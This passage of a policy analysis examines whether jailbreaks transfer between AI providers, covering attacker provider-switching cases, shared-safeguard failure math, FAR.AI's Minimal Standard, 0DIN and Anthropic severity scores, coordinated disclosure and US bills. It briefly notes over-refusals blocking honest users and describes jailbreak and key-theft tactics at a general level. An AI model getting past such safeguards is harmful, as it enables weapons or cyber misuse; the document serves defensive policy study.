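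GAO's results support only part of the weakest-provider argument. They show that investigators could reach four providers and that a first refusal did not stop them. But the investigators kept trying each platform until they got past its safeguards, so the tests don't measure how often attackers switch. Switching would hardly have mattered in these two scenarios, because even the slowest platform took less than 12 hours. The choice of provider matters much more when safeguards are as unequal as those in FAR.AI's tests.

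### Documented use of several providers by one actor

If attackers often switch providers, investigators should find some of them using several companies' models. Two of the cyber cases in Anthropic's threat report come close to showing this.

GTG-50020 stole keys for several providers and used them to continue attacking the AI vendor and other targets. The group's software switched automatically to a victim's keys once it had them, which moved the cost and the suspicion onto the victim. The group would have had reason to do this even if no model had ever refused it, and Anthropic does not describe a refusal as the reason for the switch.

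The hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a set of AI agents, some of which vetted findings from different AI models. Those models might have come from several companies or just one. Programmers also commonly check one model's work with another to catch mistakes.

These cases are good evidence that skilled attackers can get access to several providers, but weak evidence that refusals make them switch. Anthropic chose them as notable examples and says they are not typical misuse. More importantly, a company has little information about attackers who leave. If someone made one forbidden request to Claude, got a refusal and went to a competitor, Anthropic would see only an account that made one forbidden request. The competitor might see only the request that worked. The two companies would have to match their records to count such moves.

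The clearest account of a user switching providers because of refusals involves a company investigating a breach of its own systems. According to the senators' letter, an OpenAI model had breached them, and American models' refusals kept the company from making much use of those models in its investigation, so it had to rely on a Chinese one. The senators mention the incident in a single sentence while arguing for more dependable access to American models, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The American companies lost an honest user because of the refusals, and an attacker could have turned to the same Chinese model.

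## Common safeguards, severity scores and shared disclosure

Making every company's safeguards equally strong could stop attackers from taking a refused request to a company with weaker ones. If the safeguards are also similar, they may fail on the same prompts, which would let one jailbreak work at every company.

### Five providers and one prompt

Suppose five providers each have a 10% chance of letting a given jailbreak prompt through. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails is

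1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 = 0.41, or 41%

If all five providers use identical safeguards, the prompt works on all of them or none, and the chance that at least one fails drops to 10%. But the chance that all five fail is then also 10%, compared with one in 100,000 if the failures were independent. The table includes two other arrangements.

| Safeguards | At least one provider fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
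| Separate, with independent failures | 41% | 0.001% |
| Separate, but half of each provider's failures come from a weakness that all five share | 27.5% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |
| Separate, plus a shared filter that misses 10% of prompts | 4.1% | 0.0001% |

Real providers are probably closest to the second row, since jailbreaks transfer more often than chance would explain but far from always. Providers also differ in strength, which the table does not reflect. The last row assumes that the shared filter's misses are unrelated to weaknesses in each company's own safeguards.

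An attacker who wants one answer and can try every provider needs only one provider's safeguards to fail. One prompt gives this attacker a 41% chance of success against separate safeguards, while reaching the same chance against identical safeguards takes five unrelated prompts. The relative difference shrinks as the attacker tries more prompts. After ten unrelated prompts, the chance of succeeding at least once is 65% against identical safeguards and more than 99% against separate ones.

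The chance that all five fail matters more once a working prompt becomes public. Anyone can then use it on the service they already have, including people who would never have switched providers. Honest users also have no unaffected service to switch to while the companies repair the flaw. When Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, its customers could move to other companies' models, but with identical safeguards the same bypass would have worked on those too. A jailbreak that works on five services is also more valuable to attackers, who would probably search harder for it, so the 10% chance might rise. On the other hand, a single repair would fix all five services.

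### A shared minimum, shared rules or a shared filter

The identical safeguards in the example are an extreme case, and most proposals for common standards would leave companies much more freedom. A common minimum sets a level of resistance that every provider must reach, but each chooses how to reach it. Suppose five providers let through 1%, 1%, 10%, 20% and 30% of jailbreak prompts, and their failures are again independent. Then 51% of prompts get past at least one of them. If a minimum requires the two weakest providers to cut their rates to 10%, this falls to 29%, and the failures remain independent. Replacing all five sets of safeguards with one that misses 10% would reduce the figure further, to 10%, but the two best providers would let through ten times as many prompts as before.

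If every company forbade the same requests, transfer tests would be easier to interpret, because a given answer would break the rules at every provider or at none. Common rules would not make the models fail on the same prompts, since even Chang and colleagues' identically trained models often broke on different ones. Companies would struggle to agree on erotic fiction or political satire, where their policies and the laws they operate under differ, but agreement on biological weapons is more realistic.

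A common filter comes closest to the identical safeguards in the example, but every company that uses it also gets the same false alarms. If it wrongly blocks a virologist's question, the virologist can't get an answer from a competitor that uses the same filter. Companies could share a filter but apply different rules, as OpenAI's open-weight safeguard model already allows. They might still miss the same disguised request if the filter can't detect what is being requested.

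Companies can also share a way of testing without changing their safeguards. In February 2026 MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, introduced a common classification of single-message jailbreaks. It assigns each attack to exactly one category based on how the attack manipulates the model, so two testers can check whether they tested the same kinds of attack. MLCommons also recommends running each test with and without the attack, which would supply the baseline that many published comparisons lack.

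### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues propose a common minimum in their report on FAR.AI's July tests. Under their Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a developer should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of a listed jailbreak reliably gets harmful help. The list consists of the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's collection and systematic combinations of them. The standard covers the same five domains as the tests.

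Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. FAR.AI based the standard on publicly described defenses that several companies already use, so a service that fails lacks protection its competitors have. A service that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks or in other domains. The July tests found universal jailbreaks only on the Grok and Gemini models. They found none on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the successors to those two models.

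The standard specifies a result, but the report also recommends ways to reach it:

- monitoring the model's reasoning and its internal representations
- filtering prompts and answers independently, with filters that can read encoded text and text in images and that take earlier messages into account
- training the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's
- testing combinations of jailbreak techniques instead of one technique at a time

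Developers could combine these layers differently, so adopting the standard would not necessarily leave them all vulnerable to the same attacks. It could still make shared weaknesses more likely, because if every company trains its safeguards on the same 67 techniques, those safeguards may all be strong against the listed techniques and weak against any that are missing. The most important omission in version 1.0 is methods that revise a prompt in response to the target's answers, though Timm and colleagues plan to update the standard as attacks and defenses develop.

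It is unclear how quickly a provider with weak safeguards could comply. The report says that meeting the standard means implementing known defenses, but it attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic first deployed its trained filters in May 2025, and OpenAI first deployed its layered defenses in July 2025. A company that copied the published designs would avoid some of that work, but it would still have to adapt them to its own models and traffic.

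The tests also measure only whether harmful requests get through, so a model that refused everything would pass. A regulator that adopted the standard would also need to limit refusals of harmless requests, so that companies couldn't comply by refusing far more than necessary. The standard cannot make attacks harder for someone who uses an open-weight model, because the recommended monitors and filters depend on a hosted service.

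FAR.AI cannot enforce its standard and relies on publicity from its leaderboard. It wrote the standard, runs the tests and publishes the ranking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many frontier developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI and helped write the standard. These relationships give the organization unusual expertise, but a standard with legal force would need testers who depend less on the companies they grade.

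### Two severity scores that treat transfer differently

Companies that share information about jailbreaks need some way to agree on which ones are urgent. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreak reports, published a scoring formula for this purpose in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F)

V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works, and F the average quality of the harmful answers. All four run from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers with an average quality of 80%:

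10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.198 + 0.24) = 6.93

The original post gives the total as 6.77 because of an arithmetic error. The current page, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, rounds two thirds to 0.667 instead of 0.66 and gives a total of 6.95.

Transfer accounts for up to four of the ten points. With five vendors and ten models, a jailbreak that works on a single model gets 0.65 points for breadth, and one that works on all of them gets 4.

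How 0DIN counts affected vendors and models can change a score considerably. 0DIN also scored a jailbreak that the security company HiddenLayer had published. The jailbreak had its widest effect on the drug test, where it affected five of seven vendors and nine of 15 models. But 0DIN caps the denominators at five vendors and, in the original version, ten models, so these shares counted as 100% and 90%. The jailbreak scored 7.06, but would have scored 5.9 without the caps.

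0DIN partly accounts for models that answer forbidden requests too readily. A jailbreak can qualify for a reward only if it works on at least one model other than Cohere's Command R and those from xAI and Mistral. The original version of this rule also excluded Chinese models on some tests. But once a jailbreak qualifies, the excluded models can raise its score. Of the five vendors in the HiddenLayer example, only Anthropic and OpenAI were outside the original exclusions. Counting just their four affected models, under the same caps, would reduce the points for breadth from 3.85 to 1.6. Subtracting each model's baseline compliance would be more precise than excluding whole vendors.

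The original tests also included one on the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, a subject that only some providers restrict. Only models with this restriction counted for that test, and most of them were Chinese. 0DIN found that restrictions were weakest in the models themselves, stronger in the APIs and strongest in the apps, so many jailbreaks that worked on a model failed in the finished product. The five current tests no longer include this subject. They cover two drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and copyrighted text.

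Anthropic takes nearly the opposite approach in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Unreliable output lowers this score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.
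- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

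Breadth measures the range of tasks a jailbreak works on, so working on several companies' models does not raise its breadth score. Its capability gain may be zero if other available models or tools can already do what it unlocks. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, regardless of the other measures. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

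Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how far the scores can diverge. Both work on two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%. The first works on all ten models across all five vendors, but it helps find only software flaws that any scanner can find. The second works on a single model and helps find flaws that no other tool can.

| Jailbreak | 0DIN's score | Anthropic's draft scale |
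|---|---|---|
| Works everywhere, adds nothing new | 8.4 | Level 0 |
| Works on one model, adds a new capability | 5.05 | Above 0, and possibly critical |

In practice the scales cover different subjects, since 0DIN's current tests include no cyberattacks and Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks. But the reversal comes from how each scale treats other companies' models. 0DIN's score measures how widely a technique works, which matters to someone deciding whom to warn. Anthropic's measures what an attacker gains, which matters more to a company or government deciding whether to withdraw a model.

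Anthropic's approach can understate the capability gain from a jailbreak that transfers. Suppose the same prompt makes five companies' models produce something that none of them would produce otherwise. If each company counts the other four jailbroken models as tools the attacker already has, all five can report no capability gain, even though the attacker has gained a great deal. Anthropic's description of the baseline includes scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable resources, but it is unclear whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts. The simplest solution is to compare the jailbreak with what was available before anyone had found it.

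A third proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends judging a jailbreak by the range of prompts it works for, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the output is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. These criteria do not include the number of vendors affected, but government testers would try each reported jailbreak on models from across the industry before assessing it. Officials could then see both how many of these models a jailbreak works on and how much harm it enables, without a formula that combines the two into one score.

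### Reporting a jailbreak that affects several companies

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on eight services has to warn eight companies before the details become public. The software industry uses coordinators for this, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of security flaws to the affected companies since 1988.

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published the notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Two people had each reported a technique that worked on many services with almost the same wording. One affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's models, and the other affected all of these except Meta AI. The center considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but warned that the number of services affected increased the risk. The notice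 gives no success rates, so it is evidence that the jailbreaks transferred between services but not of how reliably they did so.

The center notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI 50 days before publication, Meta 38 days before and X only 17 days before. The notice reports that various vendors had responded and changed their services, but it includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw. It also marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak but lists it among the affected services. The notice therefore doesn't make clear which companies fixed which problems.

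This system suits jailbreaks less well than ordinary software flaws. One patch may repair every product that contains the same faulty code, but a jailbreak prompt can succeed on different models for different reasons, so one company's fix may not help another. Companies still benefit from receiving the prompt because each can test its own safeguards against it.

Many researchers have no clear way to report a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete ways to report them in August 2026. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies relied on bounty programs that researchers could join only if they were accepted and signed a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements restrict disclosure indefinitely and don't clearly allow a participant to tell another company that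 its model has the same flaw. The restrictions therefore matter most for the jailbreaks that transfer best, because those affect the most other companies.

Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which doesn't pay for reports, avoids this problem. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. They can also report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

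Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, and called SpaceXSI in its current usage policy) excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines and directs users to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, which offered no way to describe a jailbreak method and did not guarantee a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model gave instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but a company that ignored a report like this would also have been slow to learn of other jailbreaks.

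Companies also have reasons to avoid learning about jailbreaks or to play them down. A record of a known flaw could help someone who later sues for negligence, and a serious jailbreak undermines a company's claim that testers failed to break its model. Most companies do their own grading of the reports they receive, often by unpublished criteria, so the same jailbreak can be a top priority at one company and a minor issue at another.

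Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year and grade them by one published standard. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and the researcher could publish after a fixed period. The length of that period matters more for jailbreaks that transfer. If one company needs two weeks to fix the flaw and another needs ten, publishing after the first fix leaves the slower company exposed for eight weeks. The proposal includes a time limit because waiting indefinitely for the slowest company would let it suppress the finding.

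CNAS proposes giving a similar job to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce reported jailbreaks, share the results within the government and authorize public disclosure. This would help officials avoid another improvised response like the one to Fable 5, but researchers would need the government's permission to publish.

Some channels for shared disclosure already exist. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use this agreement routinely and publish how much they use it. They also favor shared datasets for training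 filters, which should stop known jailbreaks from spreading but could give the filters more of the same blind spots. In July, FAR.AI practiced a form of coordinated disclosure by giving frontier companies its full report before publishing a version without the details of successful jailbreaks.

### What the bills in Congress would make common

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would standardize.

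The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to setting a common minimum. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and officials working inside the companies would test them before release or internal use. The effect on jailbreaks would depend on standards that nobody has written yet. Companies could still build different safeguards if the standards only required a level of resistance, but requiring a specific filter design would make those safeguards more alike.

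The MONITOR Act would require companies to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator applied the same jailbreak test to every applicant, it would in effect set a common minimum, even if the companies' safeguards differed widely. Independent organizations would do the testing, so the regulator would also have to make sure they all applied the same test.

The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced the original version in July, describing a uniform standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risks. A summary of that version from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists transparency reports, mandatory reports of critical safety incidents and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Rules like these could reveal which companies have weak safeguards without requiring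 them to reach any particular level.

None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so companies could still face different requirements within the United States. People would also keep using foreign open-weight models they have already downloaded.

A narrower bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would let companies and other groups share more information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). This could help a warning about a transferable jailbreak reach every affected provider, whatever safeguards each one uses.

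Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures, including the common standards, would take effect only after 18 months. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.
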